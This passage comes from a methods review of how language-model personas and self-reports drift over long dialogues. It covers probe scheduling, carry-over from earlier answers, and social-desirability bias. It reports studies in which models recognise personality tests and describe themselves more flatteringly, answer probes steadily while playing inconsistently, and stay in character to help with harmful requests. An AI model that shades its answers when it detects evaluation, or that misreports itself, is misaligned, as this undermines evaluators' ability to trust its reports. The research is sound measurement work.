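where $k = 3$ is the number of occasions and $N$ the number of series. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if $\chi^2$ exceeds 5.99. In the printed results, significance begins at a $W$ of roughly 0.0075, which implies

$$N = \frac{5.99}{2 \times 0.0075} \approx 400$$

Choi and colleagues repeated every questionnaire ten times, at temperature zero, to even out the effects of order. Twenty conversations with two speakers would give 400 series if each repetition counted separately. But ten repetitions on the same transcript are not independent, and counting them as if they were makes very slight tendencies statistically significant. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score for psychoticism, a trait linked to aggression, counts as drifting with a $W$ of 0.007.

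Some changes are far too consistent to dismiss as noise, which would not push the scores in the same direction in so many conversations. For LLaMA 3.1 70B, all six friendship scales have a $W$ above 0.5, and the three scales for manipulative, callous and narcissistic traits have values around 0.4.

The unchanged scales are harder to interpret, because the test only detects changes that many conversations share. A model that grew more extraverted in ten conversations and less extraverted in the other ten would appear stable, as would one whose answers varied at random. Counting significant changes could therefore make small models look steadier than they are. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests on language models, reports that the larger versions of Google's Flan-PaLM answered personality tests more reliably than the 8B version. If small models are noisier, real drift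 in them is harder to detect, and fewer of their changes will be significant.

*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) first measured random variation by having models play patients and fill in a clinical questionnaire in 50 independent runs. For 30% of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 runs gave the same score. For five of the six models, the average spread was 2% to 4% of the mean. When the conversation then continued for nine neutral exchanges, scores rose in four of five models. A steady rise is easier to recognise as drift when random variation is this small.

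The direction is also interesting because a patient whose character simply faded might be expected to report fewer symptoms, although convergence on a model's default could raise or lower a score. Without any character, the models' own scores covered nearly the whole scale.

### Assigned characters and model size

Choi and colleagues next tested whether assigning a character would stabilize the two models they considered most prone to drift, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 405B. They wrote 20 characters who were emotionally sensitive and easily influenced, and another 20 who were outgoing and goal-oriented. GPT-4o kept 5 of the 40 scales unchanged without a character, 6 with the sensitive characters and 2 with the goal-oriented ones. LLaMA kept 7 unchanged without a character, 10 with the sensitive characters and 16 with the goal-oriented ones. They concluded that assigning a character does not guarantee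 a stable identity, and that the choice of model matters more.

There is little evidence that a character helped GPT-4o. LLaMA's improvement may partly reflect the smaller sample, since each type of character had only 10 conversations, compared with 20 in the main experiment, which makes the same tendency less likely to reach significance. Six of the 16 scales that showed no significant change with goal-oriented characters had $W$ values that would have been significant in the main experiment's Friedman test.

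Other studies offer little support for the idea that larger models generally drift more. Kovač and colleagues found no clear effect of size. Stability rose with size among the Qwen models, but the larger ones had also been trained on more text. The LLaMA-2 models were mostly unstable at every size, and different versions of the 7B Mistral model varied widely. Their group, Flowers Team, now runs the *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, which applies the rank-order measure to newer models and adds a second questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory.

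Ding and colleagues used coding sessions to test 23 models from ten organisations. Neither a model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted how far it drifted. The models read a recorded session that they had not produced, so their drift cannot have come from treating their own made-up statements as true, the mechanism that Choi and colleagues proposed.

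## When in a long dialogue to ask

Choi and colleagues first gave questionnaires at theme 12. Some other researchers who use forked probes ask at a few preset turns or at evenly spaced points, while Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, asked after every turn of a guessing game. The schedule affects which changes a study can find and how much it costs.

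### Open questions to a simulated client

In *SPASM*, language models play both the client and the responder in each conversation. A program draws the client's age, occupation, city, mood and problem from lists. One model call rejects implausible combinations, such as an 18-year-old student planning a pension, and another turns each remaining one into a short description for the client to act out.

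The client then answers three open questions. The one on "concerns" asks what values or principles guide their decisions "in this situation", the one on "emotion" asks how they usually cope with stress or uncertainty, and the one on "motivation" asks what motivates them at this stage of life. The same questions return during the conversation as forked probes. Written out in full, the cosine distance between a new answer and the first one is

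$$\text{Drift}_t = 1 - \frac{\text{emb}(r_t)\cdot\text{emb}(r_0)}{\lVert\text{emb}(r_t)\rVert\,\lVert\text{emb}(r_0)\rVert}$$

where $r_0$ is the answer before the conversation and $r_t$ the answer at turn $t$. The result is 0 when the lists of numbers that stand for the two answers point in the same direction, and it can never exceed 2.

To get one number per conversation, the researchers plot drift against turns and take the area under the curve. With probes at turns $t_0, t_1, \ldots, t_m$, the usual way to compute such an area is

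$$A = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\text{Drift}_{t_{j-1}} + \text{Drift}_{t_j}}{2}\,(t_j - t_{j-1})$$

The last factor is the gap between two probes, so the formula also works when the gaps are unequal. But the area is a poor guide to when the change happened. Suppose drift rises steadily from 0 to 0.2 over ten turns in one conversation, while in another it jumps immediately to 0.1 and stays there. Both areas are about 1, although the first client ends twice as far from its starting point and is still drifting. Areas also grow with conversation length, so they are comparable only between conversations of equal length.

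The researchers used this measure to test a change in how each model receives the conversation. Chat models expect a transcript with "user" and "assistant" labels, which can confuse a model that is playing the user. The new method labels every message as the model's own or its partner's. The test covered 50 clients, with three conversations per client and at most 20 messages per conversation.

The new labels reduced drift on all three questions when GPT-4o-mini played both sides, by 0.024 for concerns, 0.042 for emotion and 0.031 for motivation. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the reduction for motivation was only 0.006, which could easily be chance. The new labels had a much larger effect on role confusion. Human raters found that one speaker had slipped into the other's role in 82% of sampled GPT-4o-mini conversations with the ordinary labels, and in none with the new ones.

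The upward bias of cosine distance matters little here, because it affects both sets of labels. The phrase "in this situation" is a larger problem. Before the conversation, it refers to the situation in the client's description, but ten messages later it may refer to whatever the two speakers have just discussed, so a client with unchanged values could reasonably give a different answer.

### Ten cuts in a hundred rounds

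Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated the whole dialogue first and chose the probe positions afterwards. For a dialogue of $t$ rounds and $n$ cuts, the cuts fall at

$$k_i = \left\lfloor \frac{i\,t}{n-1} \right\rfloor, \qquad i = 0, 1, \ldots, n-1$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With 102 rounds and ten cuts, this gives rounds 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102. Each copy of the dialogue carries a single test question.

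The seven models were Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Qwen3 (4B and 30B), Llama-Nemotron (8B and 49B) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Besides the personality questions, the tests included general instructions, requests that a model should or should not refuse, and questions about each character's background. A judge model also rated every reply in the dialogues for knowledge of the character, style and staying in character. These ratings need no probe question, so they are available for every round.

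The ratings fell in both kinds of dialogue, but much sooner when the user made ordinary requests. In those dialogues, the ratings were significantly worse than at the start by round 7 and never recovered. In interviews about the character, they became significantly worse only in the final rounds.

The loss is easiest to measure in the models' vocabulary. The researchers used software to find combinations of words that distinguish a model playing a character from the same model without one. Gemini playing Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, used words such as "magnificent", while plain Gemini was more likely to describe itself as an AI. After the full dialogue, the software found 41% fewer distinguishing combinations than before it (95% interval 37% to 46%). The models used fewer words typical of the character and more words typical of the plain model, which supports the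 view that characters fade towards the model's default.

Answers to safety questions moved the same way. Characters started out more willing than the plain model to help with harmful requests, and then refused more of them as the dialogue went on. This may be an improvement in safety, but it is also further evidence that the character is disappearing. Larger models lost less of their character, though even the largest lost a significant amount. Choi and colleagues found the opposite relationship with size in models without an assigned character.

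The interviews may have helped the models stay in character because they consist almost entirely of questions such as "What are your core values?" Each in-character answer stays in the context as an example for the next. An interview is effectively a long series of in-line probes, so the slower decline in interviews may partly be a carry-over effect.

### A secret target after every turn

Luo and colleagues designed a game in which one model receives ten numbers between 0 and 99 and secretly chooses one. A second model tries to identify it with yes/no questions. Another version uses ten things from different categories, such as a panda and the Eiffel Tower. Each candidate has an index from 0 to 9. After every turn, the researchers copy the game and, in the copy, ask the first model for the index of the candidate it chose.

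A player who has chosen a number has no legitimate reason to give a different index later, however the conversation goes. This makes the game useful here, although its target isn't an identity or a value.

The main measure is the drift rate, the number of times the index changes divided by the number of turns $T$:

$$\text{drift rate} = \frac{\text{number of changes}}{T}$$

Luo and colleagues' slides from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop show the target being chosen at turn 0 and then five turns of dialogue. If the six answers in such a game were 4, 4, 7, 7, 4 and 4, the index would have changed twice in five turns, a drift rate of 40%.

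The researchers also read the probability the model gives to each index. They compare successive turns with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_t \parallel P_{t-1}) = \sum_{i=0}^{9} P_t(i)\,\ln\frac{P_t(i)}{P_{t-1}(i)}$$

where $P_t(i)$ is the probability of index $i$ after turn $t$. The value is 0 if nothing has changed.

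The drift rate and the divergence can give very different results, because the drift rate counts a change of target only when the model's top choice changes. Suppose there are only two candidates, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If these become 0.4 and 0.6, the top choice changes, but the divergence is only 0.08. If they become 0.95 and 0.05 instead, the top choice stays the same, but the divergence is 0.33.

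The results contain similar cases:

| Model | Drift rate, numbers | KL, numbers | Drift rate, things | KL, things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0.66 | 23% | 0.75 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 0.99 | 11% | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 0.62 | 38% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not reported | 12% | not reported |

When choosing among things, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer often while its probabilities barely moved, as would happen if several candidates were nearly tied. Seed-1.6 showed the opposite pattern when choosing numbers, with large shifts in probability but few changes of answer. Most models changed their answer at least once in every game.

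Luo and colleagues interpret this as a hidden goal that drifts, but the models may never have chosen a target. Nothing in the transcript records a choice, so the model has to work out the target again from the text each time. If a model made no choice and spread its probability evenly over the candidates its answers had left open, each question that halved the number of candidates would produce a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. GPT-4o averaged 0.66 with numbers, and the judge model found no contradictions in its answers. This shows that a changing answer need not mean that the model has abandoned an earlier one, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4o played this way, since other patterns can give the same average.

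Chance is another possible cause. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, but they don't report asking twice at the same point in the same game. If two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference could swap them.

The researchers ask the probe on a forked copy of the game, so past questions don't affect later turns. But the probe still affects the original game, because the opening instructions tell the model that a "sudo user" may ask for the index and that it must then reply with the index alone. This warning stays in the context throughout and might encourage the model to settle on a target, in which case an unwarned model would drift more.

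A training experiment by Luo and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its probabilities close to those at the first probe. Its drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, but the judge found contradictions in every game both before and after training. The model learned to answer the probe more steadily without playing more consistently.

### Turns, tokens and events

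All three studies count turns, but a turn can be a single "yes" in the guessing game or a week's meal plan in a dialogue of ordinary requests. The right unit depends on the suspected cause of drift. If drift comes from the system prompt receiving a smaller share of attention, the number of tokens should matter. If the model is copying its own earlier lapses, the number of replies may be a better measure.

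Researchers can record both turns and tokens and check whether the result depends on which they use. Luz de Araujo and colleagues replotted their results against tokens, and the differences between interviews and ordinary requests remained. Length alone therefore does not explain the faster decline in one kind of dialogue.

When a researcher suspects that a specific event causes the change, probing just before and just after that event is better than probing at even intervals. Ding and colleagues do this when software replaces the older part of a coding session with a summary, and the same could be done for a change of subject or a new instruction. Evenly spaced probes may fall several turns away from the event, and anything else that happens in those turns could also explain the change.

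The effects of a question's position and the conversation's content can also be hard to separate, as in Choi and colleagues' conversations, which become more personal as they continue. Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated each dialogue twice, with the user's messages in a different order each time. Their ordinary requests include "Who made you?", which could push a character into admitting that it is an AI. If that question always came at the same round, its effect would look like an effect of length. Using two orders reduces this problem, though more would be better.

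The order of the probe questions matters only if they are asked in the same copy of the conversation. A researcher who asks them all in one copy to save money should shuffle them each time. Each answer can still influence the next, but shuffling keeps that influence from always falling on the same questions.

### The price of each position

Suppose a researcher asks 25 questions at 50 positions in a dialogue and takes five samples of each answer. That makes

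$$50 \times 25 \times 5 = 6{,}250$$

calls to the model for one dialogue. With six positions, the number falls to 750.

The number of calls understates the difference between schedules, because every call includes the dialogue up to that point. A probe after turn 40 is therefore far more expensive than one after turn 2. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the dialogue alone accounts for the following input:

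| Probes after turns | Calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, and so on to 49 | 6,250 | 306 million |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 49 | 750 | 37 million |
| 0, 1, 3, 8, 20, 49 | 750 | 20 million |

Concentrating the six positions near the start saves almost half the tokens compared with spacing them evenly. Some companies charge less for text that a model has recently processed. This lowers all three bills, because the 125 calls at each position begin with the same dialogue.

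Asking questions at many points in a dialogue quickly becomes impractical as the test set grows. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used 1,098 test items, plus others specific to each character, and 36 dialogues per model. Testing at nine points after the start therefore required over 350,000 answers from each model. Generating all the responses took about 700 GPU hours.

Asking at fewer positions leaves more calls for sampling each answer. With 6,250 calls, a researcher with six positions could take about 41 samples of each answer instead of five. This would cut the sampling noise at each position by almost two-thirds. The extra samples matter, since Ding and colleagues' five-answer pilot was misleading. Asking at many positions also gives more chances for false alarms. If nothing has changed and a researcher compares each of 49 later positions with the first at the usual 5% level, she should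 expect two or three "significant" differences by chance.

Asking at closely spaced turns is less wasteful when the change is gradual, because a line fitted to the answers uses all of them. It is a poor choice for a researcher who wants to know whether the model has changed by turn 49 and doesn't care when.

Whatever the schedule, the position before the first turn should get the most samples. Every later answer is compared with this baseline, so chance error in it makes the whole dialogue look as if it had drifted. A standard rule for comparing several groups with one control is to give the control $\sqrt{k}$ times as many samples as each of the $k$ other groups. With five later positions, the baseline should get about 2.2 times as many samples as each.

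### Changes that fall between probes

Early changes are easy to miss. Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked no test questions between the start and round 11, by which point the models were already significantly worse at questions about their character's background. The test results therefore can't show whether the decline happened at once or over ten rounds. Only the ratings of the dialogue itself cover every round, and they show the first significant decline in the ordinary requests at round 7.

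Cuts at rounds 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 102 would have cost less and put four positions before round 11. They would also have matched real use better, because a dialogue of over 100 rounds is longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. However, only one cut would fall between rounds 32 and 102, which is too few to date the late decline in the interviews.

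A few widely spaced probes can also make a sudden change look gradual. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) tracked how far an agent built on GPT-4o-mini moved from its initial description. In one run, the distance stayed low, jumped at around turn 11 and then levelled off. With probes only at turns 0 and 20, the same run would look like a steady change, and a researcher might look for a gradual cause, such as the lengthening context, instead of checking what happened at turn 11. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how common such jumps are.

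Some changes reverse during a conversation. In the dialogues of ordinary requests, the quality of the characters' answers to general instructions rose for a while and then fell, though it stayed above its starting level. A before-and-after comparison would show only a modest improvement. The evidence for this curve is weak because the judge model's verdicts on general instructions agreed with a human rater's only slightly more often than chance. In the guessing game, if the answers are 4, 4, 7, 7, 4 and 4, someone who asks only at the start and the end finds no drift. For the same reason, drift rates from studies with different gaps between probes are not comparable.

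Asking at evenly spaced turns can give misleading results when the dialogue itself follows a regular cycle. Canaverde and colleagues' simulated users gave a new instruction every ten turns. A researcher who measured only at turns 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41 would have seen only the recoveries and concluded that the models never got worse. Choosing turns at random within each stretch of the dialogue avoids this.

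With forked probes, the researcher can choose later positions based on earlier answers. She can save the transcript, probe six positions, and return to the interval where the answers changed. If they changed between turns 10 and 20, she can ask at turn 15, then halfway through whichever half contains the change, and so on. At most four extra positions will identify the turn, for a total of 1,250 calls instead of 6,250. The method assumes one lasting change that is large compared with the noise, and it requires the same version of the model to still be available. Because she picked the interval for its differing answers, the researcher should confirm the change with fresh samples on both sides. With in-line probes, she would have to run a new conversation to go back, because a question added at turn 15 would alter every turn after it.

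## Earlier questions and answers left in the dialogue

With forked probes, a model's answer at turn 15 cannot affect its answer at turn 40. With in-line probes it can, because the earlier questions and answers stay in the dialogue. A researcher who asks ten times in the same dialogue takes her last measurement after nine earlier questions and answers.

### How an old answer affects a new one

The simplest possible explanation for a repeated answer is that the model copies the earlier one. Language models are good at continuing patterns, and a transcript where the same rating question has already been answered "4" twice contains an obvious pattern. A model may also treat its earlier answer as a commitment. If it has told a user that it prefers Python, it may give the same answer when she rephrases the question, because speakers in written dialogue usually agree with what they said before.

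When a question is repeated word for word, a model may give the same answer because it is copying its earlier answer or because it is keeping to the position it took. Reversing a 1-to-5 answer scale separates the two, since a model that copies will repeat the "4" while a model that keeps to its position will switch to "2". Both effects hide drift. If the conversation has moved a model from 4 to 3, the earlier 4 in the transcript pulls the new answer back up and makes the trait look stable.

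Earlier questions can also change a model's answers in ways the rest of the dialogue would not. After a handful of personality questions, a model may infer that someone is testing it and adjust its later answers. The questions may also pull the conversation off topic. If a coding assistant has stopped three times to describe its feelings, its context is now partly about feelings. Martorell and Bianchi's experiment can't show how long these effects would last, because they discarded each question before the next turn.

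These possibilities make a flat series of answers hard to interpret. In *Stable Personas*, self-ratings barely changed while observers' ratings of the same characters fell. A model that can see the questionnaires it has already filled in could produce flat self-ratings just by copying them. A simpler explanation here is that the prompt describes the character's symptoms, and the model can base its answers on that description at any turn. Simulated people with strong ADHD symptoms rated themselves at about 28 on a 36-point scale during the conversation, and at 29.0 in a separate experiment with fresh runs, where there was no earlier questionnaire to copy.

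### A personality test with its history kept

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) directly tested how earlier questionnaire answers influence later ones. They gave seven models a Big Five personality test with 120 statements about the model, such as "You worry about things". The models rated each statement on a five-option scale from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate", and each rating became a score from 1 to 5.

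In one condition, every item started a new conversation. In the other, the model saw all the items and answers so far:

$$r_t = f(q_t, H_{t-1}), \qquad H_{t-1} = \{(q_1, r_1), \ldots, (q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\}$$

where $q_t$ is item number $t$, $r_t$ is the answer and $H_{t-1}$ is the history. No item appeared twice in a run, and the history contained nothing but the test. The study therefore measures carry-over between different questions. Copying is probably stronger when the same question returns, but this design can't show by how much.

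To measure consistency, Sandhan and colleagues ran the test three times and changed one detail between runs: the temperature, the wording of the options, their order, the instruction or the wording of the items. They also did three runs with no changes. They compared the three resulting series of scores in four ways:

- *Total agreement rate* is the share of items that received the same score in all three runs.
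- *Euclidean distance* is, in this case, the average gap in points between two runs on the same item.
- *Trajectory consistency* compares the shape of the three series. The researchers smooth each series, rescale it to the same mean and spread, and fit a curve with an uncertainty band. At each item, they divide the width that all three bands share by the total width the bands cover, and then average the result.
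- *OCEAN consistency* applies the same procedure to the five trait scores, arranged in all 120 possible orders so that no single order affects the result.

Because of the rescaling, trajectory consistency can miss drift. If every score in one run were exactly one point higher than in another, the two curves would coincide after rescaling, and trajectory consistency would be perfect even though total agreement would be zero. A drift study needs to detect a uniform rise or fall like this, so the simpler measures are safer.

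Leaving earlier questions and answers in the dialogue increased total agreement in 26 of the 35 comparisons across seven models and five kinds of change, decreased it in eight and left it the same in one. For two of the changes, the table shows how many of the 120 items received the same score in all three runs.

| Model | Options reordered: no history | Options reordered: with history | Instruction reworded: no history | Instruction reworded: with history |
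|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 71 | 31 | 25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54 | 109 | 63 | 39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44 | 49 | 55 | 79 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29 | 52 | 31 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 31 | 47 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 43 | 16 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 65 | 80 | 52 | 52 |

Sandhan and colleagues also compared each model's scores on the same items with and without history, and all four models they examined this way changed some answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed most, followed by GPT-4 Turbo, and both ended up with clearly different trait profiles. History could shift answers while making them more consistent because consistency was measured across three runs that all had a history, while the shift was measured between runs with and without one. A researcher who saw only the runs with history would find a steady personality and could not tell that the questionnaire had helped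 produce it.

### Planted answers

The best evidence that models copy their earlier answers comes from a test in which Sandhan and colleagues falsified the history. The models had chosen option (C), "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", for only two or three of the 120 items. The researchers then rewrote the transcript so that the model appeared to have answered (C) to every earlier item. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to (C) completely, and the two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times.

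Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models draw on an intrinsic personality as well as the history, while the other two rely on the history alone. This may go too far, since a model could also resist the planted pattern because it is less inclined to copy. A hundred identical answers in a row are a much stronger pattern than a real history would contain. Still, even the more resistant models changed about a quarter of their answers because of text they had not written.

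Because (C) is always the neutral answer, this test can't show whether a model that sees 50 of its own (C) answers is repeating the letter or keeping to a neutral stance. A second analysis suggests copying. Sandhan and colleagues looked at 38 pairs of items with similar meanings, such as taking charge and trying to lead others, and 73 pairs with opposite meanings, such as distrusting people and trusting what they say. The models handled the similar pairs well but often failed to give opposite answers to the opposite pairs. A model that kept to a considered description of itself should do both.

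A longer history also had more influence. When the researchers kept only the most recent items and answers in GPT-3.5 Turbo's context, its scores moved closer to the full-history scores as they kept more. In a study with in-line probes, each measurement adds another probe to the history, so carry-over can produce a gradual trend that looks like drift.

### When history makes answers less stable

Not every study finds that keeping the dialogue history makes a model's answers more consistent. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models and found that keeping the history could greatly increase variation in the answers, mainly in small models. In their smaller 2024 study, *Personality at Scale*, history increased variation when models received items in batches, but when items came one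 at a time, it reduced variation in large models and left it very high in small ones.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the order of the items. Sandhan and colleagues kept the same order in all three runs of a comparison, while Tosato and colleagues shuffled it for every run. If earlier answers affect later ones, a fixed order makes the model look stable because the same influences are present in every run, and shuffling makes it look unstable because the influences differ. Sandhan and colleagues' own data support this explanation. When they changed the item order while keeping the history, the trait profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, while those of the two GPT models remained stable.

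Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may behave differently. Sandhan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 separately. The full-size model gave the same score in all three runs on 77 of the 120 items without history, but on only 17 with it. They suggest that the model overthinks simple items. It may look for a pattern that the user expects, try to match its earlier answers, or go with the majority of them, and it does not choose the same strategy each time. They then left the model out of their main experiments. Since most leading models now reason before answering, this exception may be a better guide to current systems than the main result. But the test covered only DeepSeek-R1 and a small model derived from it, so the result could be peculiar to DeepSeek-R1.

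### Desirable answers in longer tests

A model that recognises a personality test may give more flattering answers about itself. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied how many items of a 100-item Big Five test a model saw at once. Each batch went into a new conversation, so nothing carried over between batches. As the batches grew from one item to 20, GPT-4 described itself more favourably on all five traits.

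| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The last column gives the size of the change in human standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores differ. The average is 1.20, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 88th if scores follow a normal distribution. Salecha and colleagues also compared models using batches of one and ten. The average change was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.48 for GPT-3.5, but only 0.18 for Llama 2.

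The researchers attribute the change to the model recognizing that it is taking a test. Given five random items and asked where they came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5. The most convincing evidence is that GPT-4 gave more desirable answers to a single item when told it was taking a Big Five survey. It had no earlier items to copy from, and the effect was about as large as that of seeing five items together.

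A model that answers 20 items in one reply has already written 19 answers when it reaches the last, so copying earlier answers or staying consistent with them could also strengthen any early tilt. A general tendency to agree with statements may contribute too, since the change shrank by about half when Salecha and colleagues reworded every item as its negation. The change persisted, however, with paraphrased items, shuffled orders and different temperatures.

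Salecha and colleagues put the items in one prompt rather than spreading them over a conversation, so their figures don't directly predict the effect of in-line probes. But a researcher who asks five personality questions at turn 10 and the same five at turn 50 has shown the model ten test items by the end. If its agreeableness score rises and its neuroticism score falls, the test items, rather than the 40 turns in between, may have caused the change.

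The models in that study are now old, and the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. Tosato and colleagues' 2026 results on newer open models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, partly agree with the study's findings, since larger models described themselves as more agreeable and conscientious, and as less neurotic and manipulative. But high scores alone don't show that scores rise with the number of questions. To try to remove the bias, *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) pairs statements about different traits that sound equally desirable, so that a model can't make itself look better by preferring one of them.

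### Solomon's four groups

Suppose psychologists test whether a film changes attitudes to smoking by giving viewers a questionnaire before and after it. The first questionnaire may make viewers pay closer attention to the film, or make them repeat their old answers afterwards. A control group that fills in both questionnaires but sees no film doesn't solve this, because the first questionnaire may affect later answers only when people also see the film.

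In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a remedy that uses four groups. According to Doc McKee's teaching page *Solomon four-group design*, two groups take the first test and two do not. One group in each pair receives the treatment, and all four take the final test.

The design is easy to apply to dialogues. The treatment is the real conversation, and the control is matched filler. Half of the dialogues contain earlier in-line probes, and every dialogue ends with the same forked probe. The following scores are invented averages on a 5-point scale for a question about how much the model enjoys helping people.

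| | Earlier in-line probes | No earlier probes |
|---|---|---|
| Real dialogue | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Filler | 4.1 | 4.0 |

Without earlier probes, drift is the difference between the real dialogue and the filler:

$$3.4 - 4.0 = -0.6$$

With earlier probes, the same comparison gives

$$3.9 - 4.1 = -0.2$$

The conversation lowered the score by 0.6 points, but a researcher using in-line probes throughout would have measured a drop of only 0.2. The probes would have hidden two-thirds of the drift, and a filler control with the same probes would not have revealed this.

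The carry-over occurred mostly in the real dialogue, where the earlier probes raised the final score by 0.5, compared with 0.1 in filler. If probing and conversation acted independently, the score for the real dialogue with probes would be $3.4 + 0.1 = 3.5$ instead of 3.9. Statisticians call the remaining 0.4 an interaction. Copying the early answers would produce this pattern. Those answers are near 4 in both conditions, so copying them would hardly change the score in filler, where the model would answer 4 anyway, but would raise it in the real dialogue.

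MRC CBU's *Solomon's four group design*, a statistics guide from a Cambridge research unit, recommends testing for this interaction first. That takes a lot of data, because the interaction combines four averages, each with its own sampling noise. If single scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and each condition has $n$ independent conversations, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{drift}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

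With $\sigma = 0.8$ and 25 conversations per condition, the estimated interaction has a standard error of 0.32, so an estimate of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 256 conversations per condition. Finding no significant interaction in a small study is therefore weak evidence that in-line probes are harmless.

A researcher working with models also has a choice that Solomon didn't have. She can insert the probes and answers into a finished transcript and leave all the other messages unchanged, so that the final score reflects only the direct influence of the inserted text. Or she can ask the probes during a live conversation and let it continue, in which case the model's later replies may change and the simulated user may respond to those changes. The live version is closer to real use, but inserting the probes makes it easier to find out why the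 score changed.

Matched filler is also less neutral here than in a study with forked probes. Among pages of pseudo-Latin, the probe questions are the only text that makes sense, so they may influence a model's later answers more strongly. A second control that uses an ordinary conversation on an unrelated subject as filler would show whether this matters. The researcher could also test whether the interruption itself causes any change in the answers by replacing the earlier probes with equally abrupt factual questions, such as one about the capital of Peru.

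No published study of conversations with language models appears to have run the full design, but two studies have each tested part of it. Ding and colleagues compared real coding sessions with filler, and left no earlier probes in either. Sandhan and colleagues compared questions with and without earlier questions, but with no conversation around them. Combining their results would not show how the conversation and the earlier probes interact, because neither study includes a real dialogue with earlier probes.

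### The case for asking in the dialogue

Carry-over makes it harder for researchers to isolate the effect of a conversation, but it's also part of how people use these systems. Users ask assistants who they are and what they think. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found "Who made you?" among real requests to chatbots. A company that wants to know how its assistant behaves after a user has asked about its feelings three times should leave all three questions in the conversation, because removing them would change what is being tested.

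Sandhan and colleagues make a similar argument. They imagine a tutor whose personality shifts as it talks to a student, and point out that asking each test question in an empty chat would miss the shift. But the history in their own tests consists of questionnaire items, not tutoring, and they acknowledge that they have yet to test open-ended conversations. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo play 32 fictional characters and compared the scores with human ratings of those characters. Keeping the history reduced the average error slightly, from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5 and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4, but neither model came close to the human ratings with or without it. Random answers gave an error of 8.21.

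A researcher who tests a finished app through its chat window may be unable to copy the conversation, and the app may add instructions or stored memories that she can't see. She can still avoid carry-over from earlier probes by running many conversations from the same script and asking only once in each. For example, she could ask at turn 5 in ten conversations, at turn 20 in another ten and at turn 40 in another ten.

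Asking the question only once per conversation takes more conversations than forking does, and the comparison is noisier because the answers at turn 5 and turn 40 come from different conversations. If the app remembers users between chats, the tester also has to turn that feature off or use a new account each time. Otherwise the model may still have access to its earlier answers.

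## How a rating question moves the model's internal state

Asking only once per conversation removes the influence of earlier answers, but the model still has to read the question before it can answer. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi measured how much a question changes the state it asks about. They studied ratings of momentary states such as happiness, similar to the ratings used in welfare assessments.

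### Ratings in welfare assessments

An outsider can easily collect numeric ratings from any commercial model without access to its activations. Psychologists have used similar ratings to track people's moods for nearly a century.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the company's published report on its tests of the models, shows how a developer uses rating questions. Claude Opus 4.8 interviewed Mythos 5 about its circumstances, starting from 41 questions on subjects such as consciousness, retirement and control over its own conversations. It held about 40 interviews per question and varied its style and follow-up questions. When a question concerned something potentially negative, Mythos 5 also rated its sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), with 4 as neutral.

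Mythos 5's self-rated sentiment averaged 4.51, compared with 4.38 for Opus 4.8 and 3.5 to 3.6 for older models. Anthropic cites the average as evidence that the model is positive about its situation, and uses it to compare successive models. It also uses the ratings to see how easily an interviewer can lead the model. Ratings differed by 0.85 points between interviewers who leaned positive and those who leaned negative. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 and its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 still include self-rated sentiment in their welfare summaries.

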